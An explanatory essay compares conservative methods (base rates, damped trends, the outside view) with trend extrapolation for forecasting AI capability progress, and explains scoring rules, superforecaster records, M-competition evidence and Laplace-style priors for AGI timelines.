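# Conservatism versus trend extrapolation in forecasting AI capability progress

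## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI capability are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do and when. They range from next year's best score on a mathematics test to the decade in which machines will match people at most kinds of work. Researchers have surveyed one another about this since at least 2016, and since 2021 contest organisers have asked for forecasts precise enough to check.

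Forecasters use two competing methods. The first starts from a base rate (how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases) or from the current situation, and adjusts it only slightly. For example, a forecaster using this method to predict whether a government will fall this year would look up how often such governments fall. People call these forecasts conservative, though the word has more than one sense. The second method measures how fast something has been changing and extends the trend. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes it as "taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". A log-linear graph shows steady doubling as a straight line.

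Conservative forecasting and trend extrapolation give similar answers on many subjects, but they have often disagreed about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy on earlier questions) had given this outcome a 2.3% probability in a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* How much such a miss should count against conservative forecasting depends on what people were forecasting and how their forecasts are scored.

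### Capabilities, milestones and effects

A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do under stated conditions. Most refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes two benchmarks that recur in the forecasting record. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across many school and professional subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%. MATH consists of free-response problems from contests for strong high-school students. When MATH appeared in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of it, while the computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. Because every system faces the same problems, anyone can plot the best score over time and try to predict later scores.

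Other forecasts give a date for a broad milestone. The usual example is "human-level AI", and the date depends heavily on how that is defined. In April and May 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey defined AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050.

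In the same weeks, the same panel also answered a capability question. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 some system would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The panel therefore expected a system that can do a programmer's full day of work about twenty years before one that meets the AGI definition. These forecasts are consistent because the AGI definition covers every desk occupation and sets a limit on cost. A forecaster could predict the software date exactly and still miss the AGI date by decades.

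Other forecasts concern AI's effects on the world, such as how many people use it, what they pay for it and what happens to jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that an economic forecast of this kind combines two forecasts, one of what AI will be able to do and one of how fast it will spread through the economy. The economists they surveyed gave, on average, a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet the median economist, like the median respondent in every other group, expected annual economic growth of about 2.5%, against a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0%. Karger and colleagues attribute most of the experts' disagreement about the long run to different views of what very capable AI would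 do to the economy, and less of it to different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

AI's capabilities can advance faster than its effects on the world. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years for reasons of safety and regulation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use this example to argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. Their view fits what had happened by the autumn of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had beaten most forecasts of its capabilities, but that most forecasters had been right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by then.

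It would be wrong to conclude that effects always lag behind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, most of them recruited online and many of them early in AI careers, forecast the state of things at the end of 2025. Three of their median answers, set beside the outcomes, show errors of every kind:

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
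|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The same people were right about the mathematics, but their revenue forecast was about half the true figure and their forecast of public concern was roughly three times too high. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them a starting figure that was already out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that even with a current figure, the growth rates respondents had in mind (two- or threefold a year) would have given at most $19.2 billion. Epoch AI also suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks because they had more good data to extrapolate from. Nardo reports a similar split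 in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions, including the move from chatbots to agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones, such as an internet divided into ideological camps, mostly did not.

### Questions and probabilities

Scoring a forecast requires agreeing beforehand on what would make it right. A forecasting question therefore states an outcome, a deadline and a source for determining the result, and it resolves when someone applies those criteria to what happened. Some questions are easy to resolve. *FutureEval spring results*, from the forecasting tournament website Metaculus, gives the example of the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which resolved at $4.103 based on official figures.

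Questions about AI can be harder to resolve. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion during 2025. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April, and the question ended without an answer. The AGI question above will be resolved by a panel vote, perhaps not for decades. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters who do well in these could then be given more weight on the distant questions. This assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, which is hard to check.

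For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a probability. For a quantity or a date, a full forecast spreads probability over all the possible values, and people usually summarise it by an interval and a median, the value with half the probability on either side. The panel's experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it comes before 2100, so the years between form a 50% interval. Because these probabilities assume AGI comes before 2100, they have to be multiplied by the chance that it does. Someone who gives both of the median answers, an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and 2050 as the middle year if it happens, is putting a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%.

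Calibration is judged over many forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, about 10% of those they give a 10% chance happen, and so on. For quantities, the check is where the true values fall within the forecast distributions. Half should land above the median, so a single outcome there doesn't show that a forecaster did badly. In mid-2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, forecast MATH and MMLU scores a year ahead. He reported that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, which is consistent with good calibration, though two results are too few to prove it. If results repeatedly landed above the 95th percentile, the forecasts would be too low, too narrow or both.

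Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### Two scoring rules

Scoring rules reward calibration and also reward forecasters for moving towards 0% or 100% when they have grounds to. The commonest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some AI system will score above 90% on a certain benchmark by June. If one does, the Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If none does, it is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. (Brier's original version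 adds up the squared differences for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if a system passes the mark and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if none does. The best possible score is zero, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Reporting a more cautious or more dramatic probability makes the expected score worse.

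The two rules differ most over events that somebody thought nearly impossible, and much of the argument about AI concerns such events. If one forecaster gives an event 2%, another gives it 10%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.81, which are both very poor and fairly close together. Their logarithmic scores are −3.91 and −2.30, a gap that reflects the fivefold difference between the two probabilities. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

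A score is hard to interpret by itself because some questions are harder than others. Evaluators therefore usually score a simple rule on the same questions, such as always predicting no change, and check whether the human forecasters beat it.

### Superforecasters

Superforecasters were also identified by their Brier scores. From 2011 to 2015 the research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting geopolitical events, and the group with the best Brier score won, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts. This was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which gathered thousands of volunteers. Superforecasters were the most successful two percent of them, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating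 Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, rather than slipping back towards the average as might be expected if luck had helped them get selected.

The skill is real, but it was shown on questions that generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away. AI Impacts notes that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Success on such questions does not show how well the same people will forecast a quantity that may double several times before the deadline.

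### Two measures of "too slow"

People who say a forecast of AI progress was too slow may be referring to either of two gaps. The gap in level is how far the actual score was above the forecast score on the forecast date. The gap in time is how many months or years before that date the actual score reached the forecast level.

Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath, made in August 2025, show errors in both level and timing. Todd expected the best score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The forecast for 2026 was 62 percentage points too low with three months of the year left. The score also passed 32% at least a year earlier than forecast, and came close to the 2030 figure more than three years early.

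The gap in level and the gap in time can differ in size. In the panel's survey of spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was only 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months left in the year. The contrast is sharper near the top of a benchmark. If a forecaster expects 90% at the end of 2028 and systems reach it at the end of 2026, the gap in level can never exceed ten points, but the gap in time is two years.

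One can also express the gap in time as a ratio of speeds. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that they helped write. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised that to about 75%. At 65%, twelve months of predicted progress takes about eighteen months, so this forecast was too fast.

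A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its target date, but one that is too high cannot, because the best score so far on a benchmark can only rise. In October 2026, for example, the best score may already have passed a forecast for the end of the year. If it is still below the forecast, it could reach it by then.

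## What it means for a forecast to be conservative

Suppose the best score on some benchmark was 20% two years ago, 30% last year and 40% today. Continuing the trend gives a forecast of 70% three years from now. A forecaster who finds that too bold can be conservative in several ways, which give quite different answers.

The simplest conservative forecast is a no-change forecast, which here is 40%. A milder option is a damped trend, which extrapolates but assumes that the rate of change shrinks with each step ahead. If the yearly gain shrinks by a fifth each time, from 10 points to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, the forecast for three years ahead is 59.5%.

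A forecaster who works from base rates would set aside this benchmark's own history and look at a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. For example, if ten earlier benchmarks once had a best score of 40%, and on eight of them the best score passed 70% within three years, the base rate suggests an 80% chance that the same will happen on this one. That is slightly faster progress than the trend suggests. Whether base rates favour small changes depends on what happened in the past cases, though people tend to assume that they do.

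The remaining option is to make the forecast consistent with everything known about the subject, including what has been raising scores and whether it will continue. A forecast made this way could be almost any number.

Psychologists call the base-rate method the outside view, a term from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A forecaster taking the outside view estimates how long a team will need to write a school curriculum from how long earlier teams took, and gives little weight to this team's plan. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project that identified the superforecasters, advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting cautiously for the details of the case.

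People who recommend conservative forecasting often don't say which of these methods they mean. This matters because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### The Golden Rule

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) made the most ambitious case for conservatism in *Golden rule of forecasting*. They argued that good forecasting practice follows from a single rule, "be conservative", and defined a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They derived 28 guidelines from this definition, then searched for papers that had compared the accuracy of forecasts made with and without each guideline. Of the 105 papers they found, 102 supported the guidelines.

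On average, following a guideline reduced forecast error by 31%. The paper's headline figure expresses the same result the other way round: ignoring a single guideline raised error by more than two-fifths. (If following a guideline brings an error of 100 down to 69, ignoring it takes 69 back up to 100, which is a rise of about 45%.)

Armstrong and colleagues began with a narrower idea, forecasting less change when the situation is uncertain, but gave it up because it led to contradictions. If a poor country has just removed most of its barriers to trade and investment, past experience suggests that its growth will speed up, so a forecaster who trims the growth forecast is going against the evidence. Similarly, a seller who has just cut the price of baked beans by 20% shouldn't forecast unchanged sales, because economists know roughly how buyers respond to lower prices.

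"Golden Rule of Forecasting: Be Conservative" includes an example close to AI: Moore's law, which it describes as computer performance doubling roughly every two years. The pattern had held for more than half a century, and the paper saw reason to expect its causes to persist. It concluded that a forecaster who assumed the law would weaken, without strong evidence that the causes had changed, would not be conservative. By this definition, a forecast of continued exponential growth can be the conservative one. A critic who cites the Golden Rule to argue that a forecast of fast AI progress is reckless therefore also has to show that the forecast conflicts with what is known.

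### How strong the evidence is

The 31% average hides very uneven evidence. Seven of the 28 guidelines had no comparative evidence at all, and for another ten the size of the benefit came from a single paper. The guidelines on when to modify a trend, which matter most for AI, are among the thinnest:

| When to damp or otherwise modify a trend | Papers | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| The series is variable or unstable | 8 | 12% |
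| The trend conflicts with the forces acting on the series | 1 | 31% |
| The forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back | 1 | 43% |
| Short-term and long-term trends point in different directions | 0 | none measured |

The 43% comes from a paper on the first-year sales of new medicines, whereas people often forecast AI progress decades ahead from a few years of scores. With 13 weeks of sales data, averaging the growth of similar products gave better forecasts than a standard marketing model. This supports borrowing a trend from similar cases, but the paper did not test whether shrinking a trend towards zero helps, which the guideline also recommends.

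Everette Gardner, who helped develop the damped-trend method, agreed with the general case for conservatism but objected to the last three guidelines in the table. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) called the advice on long forecasts too cautious. Gardner regularly forecast how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers would redeem. Because of mergers and policy changes, the relevant history was often shorter than the forecast period, yet there were strong reasons to expect growth throughout. Gardner also pointed out that the end of a long-term trend first looks like a short-term departure from it, so a forecaster who damps back towards the old trend will miss the change. Gardner's example was a product whose sales growth is ending, but the same would apply to a field where progress is speeding up.

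Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, conceded that one of these guidelines had no comparative evidence and another had only one study. They defended both as logical deductions from the rule, and asked who would trust a 50-year forecast of dramatic change based on five years of data. They claimed five comparative studies for the guideline on conflicting forces, but their original table lists one paper, which used five sets of data.

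In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) made the sharpest criticism of the rule. They tried to follow it but found it hard to tell whether it recommended simple methods or whichever methods had performed well in tests. They compared several standard methods on 998 monthly series from one of the M-competitions, a set of contests between forecasting methods on real data. The damped trend did best overall, followed by ARIMA, a more complex family of statistical models. On series where the ranking of methods had stayed stable over time, ARIMA was about 35% more accurate than simpler methods, so a forecaster who took "be conservative" to mean "keep it simple" would have been much less accurate on those series.

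In their other test, Fildes and Petropoulos examined the Golden Rule's guidance for causal models, which is to shrink or even out the weights on explanatory variables when forecasters are unsure of the effects. They forecast the price of petrol from past petrol prices, crude oil prices, house building and unemployment. Equal weights gave worse forecasts than an ordinary regression, except at short range when there was very little data to fit. They accepted the rule as sensible for the average case but thought the evidence for many of the guidelines was slight and the claimed reductions in error highly uncertain.

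In their reply, Green and colleagues pointed out that the damped trend had beaten ARIMA in all eight groups of series that Fildes and Petropoulos examined, and counted this in the rule's favour. They also said that choosing a method by studying the data in advance, as Fildes and Petropoulos recommended, fits many of the guidelines. They conceded that the rule might not help with every problem, and that another study their critics had suggested would change the score from 102 papers against 3 to 102 against 4.

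That is a fair defence of the damped trend, but it makes the rule difficult to test. If any method that suits the data counts as conservative, conservative methods will nearly always outperform the others. Another commentator, Paul Goodwin, complained that "conservative" was the wrong word for the guidelines, and the reply acknowledges that its usage differs somewhat from the dictionary's. In this broad sense, the Golden Rule amounts to advice to use what is known, and it doesn't favour low forecasts over high ones.

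### How a damped trend works

Damping does favour smaller changes, and the evidence for it is much better. Gardner was working for the US Navy in the 1980s, where forecasts of demand for spare parts kept coming out too high and filling warehouses with excess stock. The usual method assumed that any trend would continue at full strength. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added one parameter to it, now usually written φ (phi), which sets how much of the trend survives each step. The forecast for h steps ahead is

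level + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × trend

The level is the current estimate of the quantity, and the trend is the current estimate of its change per step. With a level of 100, a trend of 10 and a damping factor φ of 0.8, the forecast three steps ahead adds the trend multiplied by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952 to the level, which gives about 119.5. Without damping, the forecast would be 130.

The gap widens with distance, because the damped forecast approaches a ceiling. The bracket can never exceed φ/(1 − φ), which is 4 when φ is 0.8, so this forecast can never pass 140 however far ahead it goes. Small differences in φ matter a great deal at long range:

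| φ | 3 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 108.8 | 110.0 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 119.5 | 135.7 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 124.4 | 158.6 | 190 |
| 1 (no damping) | 130 | 200 | none |

Forecasters usually use software to find the value of φ that would have given the best forecasts of the past data. Gardner describes this value as a rough measure of the trend's strength, near 1 when the trend is strong and the data have little noise, and much lower when the data are noisy. If a series consists of stretches of steady growth or decline that end unpredictably, φ/(1 − φ) is the average number of periods before the trend changes. That average is nine periods at φ = 0.9 but only one at φ = 0.5, where extrapolating any trend would be foolish.

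For quantities that grow by doubling, the forecast also depends on whether the forecaster damps the raw increase or the number of doublings. Suppose something has doubled in the past year, from 50 to 100. If the doubling continues, it will reach 800 in three years. With φ = 0.8, damping the raw yearly increase of 50 gives 198, while damping the number of doublings gives 387, almost twice as much. The same choice arises for METR's time horizons, which have been doubling.

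### What the M-competitions found

In the first M-competition, published in 1982, the researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues tested forecasting methods on 1,001 real time series. Most were company sales, industry sales or economic statistics, with some population figures. The organisers held back the end of each series, up to six years for yearly data and 18 months for monthly data, and compared the forecasts with the held-back values. Methods that extended a straight line did badly at long range and typically overshot.

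Gardner and McKenzie ran their method on the same series. The average error was 16.2% with damping allowed and 18.1% with a straight-line trend. The difference was small one step ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) and larger twelve steps ahead (16.7% against 19.9%). The median error improved less than the average, from 8.8% to 8.4%, so much of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding a small number of very bad overshoots.

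Later work mostly supported damping. Armstrong and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in seven of the eight papers with relevant evidence. In the third competition, which used 3,003 series, one other method, called Theta, was more accurate than the damped trend. When Gardner and McKenzie let software choose φ for each of those series, it damped the trend in 84% of them, and in about half of those it left hardly any trend. Gardner reports that it kept the trend at full strength in only about 12%. For ordinary business data, then, there is good evidence for expecting less change than the recent trend implies.

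The results look different for series with strong trends. Gardner and McKenzie examined a subset of 111 series by type. Most of the yearly series had a strong trend, and the method damped only about 20% of them. On average, it was about as accurate on the yearly data as the straight line. Its advantage came from quarterly and monthly data, where trends were far more erratic and it damped more than 70% of the time.

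The competition also included a commercial system called FORSYS that damped the trend in every series. It generally had the lowest median error, but its average error was high because a few of its forecasts were extremely wrong. When a series had a strong trend, its long-range forecasts fell well below the actual values. Gardner and McKenzie called damping every trend "overly conservative". Thirty years later, Gardner still recommended the damped trend as a benchmark for other methods, but warned that it may forecast too low on series with strong trends.

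*Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* reports that a method called Robust Trend did best on a set of telecommunications series that closely resembled one another. On the 1,001 mixed series of the first M-competition, the same method did worse than both damped smoothing and smoothing with no trend. How much to damp a trend depends on the kind of data, and the M-competitions mostly provide evidence about sales and economic statistics.

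### A base rate for something that has never happened

Damping needs a series of measurements, but for a milestone such as human-level AI the only record is that it hasn't happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can turn this fact into a probability. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise after N sunrises is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

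For AI, each year is a trial, and a year without human-level AI is a failure. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes 65 failures by the end of 2020. The probability of failure is 66/67 for the next year, 67/68 for the year after, and so on. Over the next 15 years, these fractions multiply to 66/81, or 81.5%, which leaves an 18.5% chance that human-level AI arrives in that time.

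In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) did nearly the same calculation, got about 20% by 2036, and then explained why the result shouldn't be trusted. Before there is any evidence, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone applying it in 1956 would have put the chance of human-level AI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. With months as trials instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for this dependence on the unit of time. After 65 years without success, the unit hardly matters (monthly trials give 18.7% instead of 18.5%), but the over-optimistic starting point still inflates the answer.

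Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a figure that reflects how hard such projects usually are. In the simplest version, a forecaster who gives the first year a 1-in-N chance, and then sees n years of failure, should give the next m years a chance of m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose a better N, Davidson looked at four reference classes. Taking 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, they lead to these results:

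| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of human-level AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1/100 | at most 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

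Davidson thought the most relevant class was technologies that a field set out to build, but his data for it consisted of 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list left out failed projects, so he had to adjust for them by judgment. Mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant class. He called all four arguments fairly weak.

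The start date also changes the forecast. With a first-year chance of 1/100, counting from 1956 gives 9% by 2036. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, gives 12%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, gives 0.2%, or 4% to 5% after adjusting for how slowly technology advanced in ancient times.

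The definition of a trial matters even more. Davidson's central estimate is 4% if each calendar year is a trial, 8% if trials follow the growth in the total work of AI researchers, and 15% if they follow the growth in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. The later figures are higher because Davidson expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, which means more trials before 2036. A base-rate forecast that defines trials by computing power includes a trend extrapolation, because the forecaster has to predict how fast computing power will grow.

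Davidson's final estimate was about 8% by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He meant this as a starting point, because the method deliberately leaves out all evidence about how close AI systems are to human abilities and how fast they are improving. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a plain-language guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that no clear event counts as the "first trial". Davidson answers such objections by saying that his results depend on the inputs and hardly at all on treating research as a series of trials. That seems right, but he chose those inputs largely by judgment.

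### The dispute over the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), argued that the lack of precedents for human-level AI makes reference classes less important, because the outside view works well when there are many past cases of the same thing. He was replying to people who think the lack of precedents makes reference classes more important, since forecasters have nothing better to go on.

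How much weight a reference class deserves depends on how good the alternative is. A detailed theory of how AI will develop is untested, so a rough reference class may be the best available check on a forecaster's enthusiasm. But engineers planned the first Moon landing from physics, not from the success rate of earlier landings.

Kokotajlo mainly objected to the term "outside view", which he had seen people use for reference classes, but also for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, trusting a gut feeling about what is likely, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His list of things people called the "inside view" also included trend extrapolation, as well as one well-known model of AI timelines. He wanted people to drop both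 terms and name the method they were using.

The wording matters because studies have shown that reference classes can improve forecasts, and Kokotajlo thought that people were wrongly crediting other habits with the same success. A forecaster who says "on the outside view this is unlikely" may have counted past cases, as Davidson did, or may simply find the idea strange. Kokotajlo also accepted a stricter standard for reference classes, which requires a good number of cases that closely resemble the one in question. Otherwise the forecaster is arguing by analogy. By that standard, human-level AI has no good reference class. A new benchmark has a much better one, because researchers have recorded what happened to scores on many earlier benchmarks.

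### Whether the reasons for caution apply to AI

The usual argument for forecasting less change than a trend implies has three premises: part of any recent rise in noisy data is luck that won't repeat, unusually fast growth tends to return to normal, and forecasters are prone to exaggerate. If all three are true of a subject, forecasting values closer to the present ones should reduce the average error.

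Noise in benchmark scores gives forecasters a reason to widen their intervals around an AI trend, but not much reason to expect no change. On a 400-question benchmark, chance will typically move the score of a system expected to solve half the questions by about 2.5 percentage points. The 54-point rise in the best FrontierMath score between the end of 2025 and September 2026 is far too large for chance to explain. The rate of progress is harder to measure than the level because the best score changes only when a better system appears, so a year may supply only a handful of points for estimating a trend.

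Expecting a return to normal only makes sense if there is a normal level to return to. A company's sales can fall back after an exceptional year, but the best score so far on a benchmark cannot fall. The rate at which it rises can slow, so after an unusually fast year a forecaster might reasonably expect a more typical one. That is a reason to move the forecast towards the long-term rate of progress, but not towards zero. Gains must shrink as scores approach 100% because the test has a maximum score, but the skill it measures may keep improving.

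There is plenty of evidence that forecasters in other fields exaggerate. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of 62 large rail projects in which the median forecast of first-year demand was 96% too high. Gardner quotes Steven Schnaars, whose 1989 book *Megamistakes* reviewed thirty years of forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars concluded that most of the forecasts had been too high and that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors. This part of the argument seems most relevant to AI, since AI companies, like railway promoters, gain from high expectations.

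But the direction of the bias depends on who is forecasting. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad underestimated progress, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than followed. If a forecaster's past predictions were too low, lowering new ones to correct for optimism will make them worse. Kokotajlo objected to such adjustments because people usually guess the size of the correction, and they consider only the bias they already have in mind.

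AI capability data look more like the strongly trending yearly series in the first M-competition than like the erratic monthly ones. On the yearly series, damping the trend made little difference on average when the data determined how much to damp. That evidence covers forecasts only up to six years ahead, so it bears somewhat on a forecast for 2030 but very little on one for 2050. For longer forecasts, the case for continuing a trend has to rest on its causes, as it did for Moore's law. Moore's law also had a half-century record, whereas the MATH benchmark only appeared in 2021.

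## What it means to extrapolate a trend

Two people can extrapolate the same figures and get very different forecasts. The data centres that OpenAI rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Over those two years, capacity grew by an average of 0.85 gigawatts a year, and it also roughly tripled each year. A forecaster could continue the first pattern with a straight line on an ordinary graph, or the second with a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

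| End of year | Adding 0.85 GW a year | Multiplying by 3.08 a year | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.8 GW | 5.9 GW | 5–6 GW (outside forecasters) |
| 2027 | 3.6 GW | 18 GW | about 12 GW (OpenAI) |

OpenAI's capacity grew by 0.4 gigawatts in one year and 1.3 in the next, but it roughly tripled both times (3.0-fold and 3.2-fold). That favours extrapolating on a logarithmic scale, and the outside forecasts for 2026 agree with the result. But OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and the logarithmic extrapolation for 2027 would be 50% higher than the company's own forecast.

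### The choices in any extrapolation

Besides the scale, a forecaster has to choose what to measure, which stretch of data to use, what curve to fit and how fast to widen the range of uncertainty.

"AI computing power" can refer to several quantities that grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Total capacity, which includes chips sold earlier, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. A forecaster who used the training growth rate to predict the computing power of chips sold would be too high by a factor of two after one year and eight after three.

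The period chosen for the extrapolation matters just as much. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold. Extrapolating that rate for two years gives 36-fold growth, while the rate since 2024 gives about sixfold growth over the same length of time.

Choosing a curve means deciding whether the growth rate will stay constant or change, and what growth depends on. Forecasters usually extrapolate the cost of a product with Moore's law or Wright's law. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. A third option is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Some quantities need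 a different scale. Benchmark scores, for example, cannot pass 100%.

### The random walk with drift

The last choice, how fast uncertainty should grow, has an exact answer if the trend follows a simple model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied such a model to the cost of technologies. It treats each year's change in the logarithm of the cost as an average change, called the drift, plus a random shock:

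log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In a random walk with drift, shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves a technology's cost permanently higher than it would have been. The more common approach is to fit a straight line through all the data and treat departures from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short-term forecasts.

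A forecaster starts from the latest value and applies the average past change once for each future step. That average depends only on the first and last data points, because the values in between cancel out. If a product's price fell from 100 to 35 over ten years, it fell by about 10% a year, and five more years at that rate would bring it to 20.7.

This forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will hit the price during the next five years, and the past ten years may have given a misleading estimate of the drift. If the forecast reaches h steps ahead, and the drift comes from m past changes, the variance of the error (its average squared size) is

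K² × (h + h²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The h term covers the new shocks. The h²/m term covers the mistaken drift, and it grows with the square of h because the forecast repeats the same mistake at every step.

With h = 5 and m = 10, the bracket is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. Its square root is 2.74, so a typical error is 2.74 times the size of a yearly shock. If K is 0.15, a typical error on the logarithmic scale is 0.41, which means the price forecast could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The forecast of 20.7 therefore has a range of about 14 to 31, and the true price should fall inside it about two times in three.

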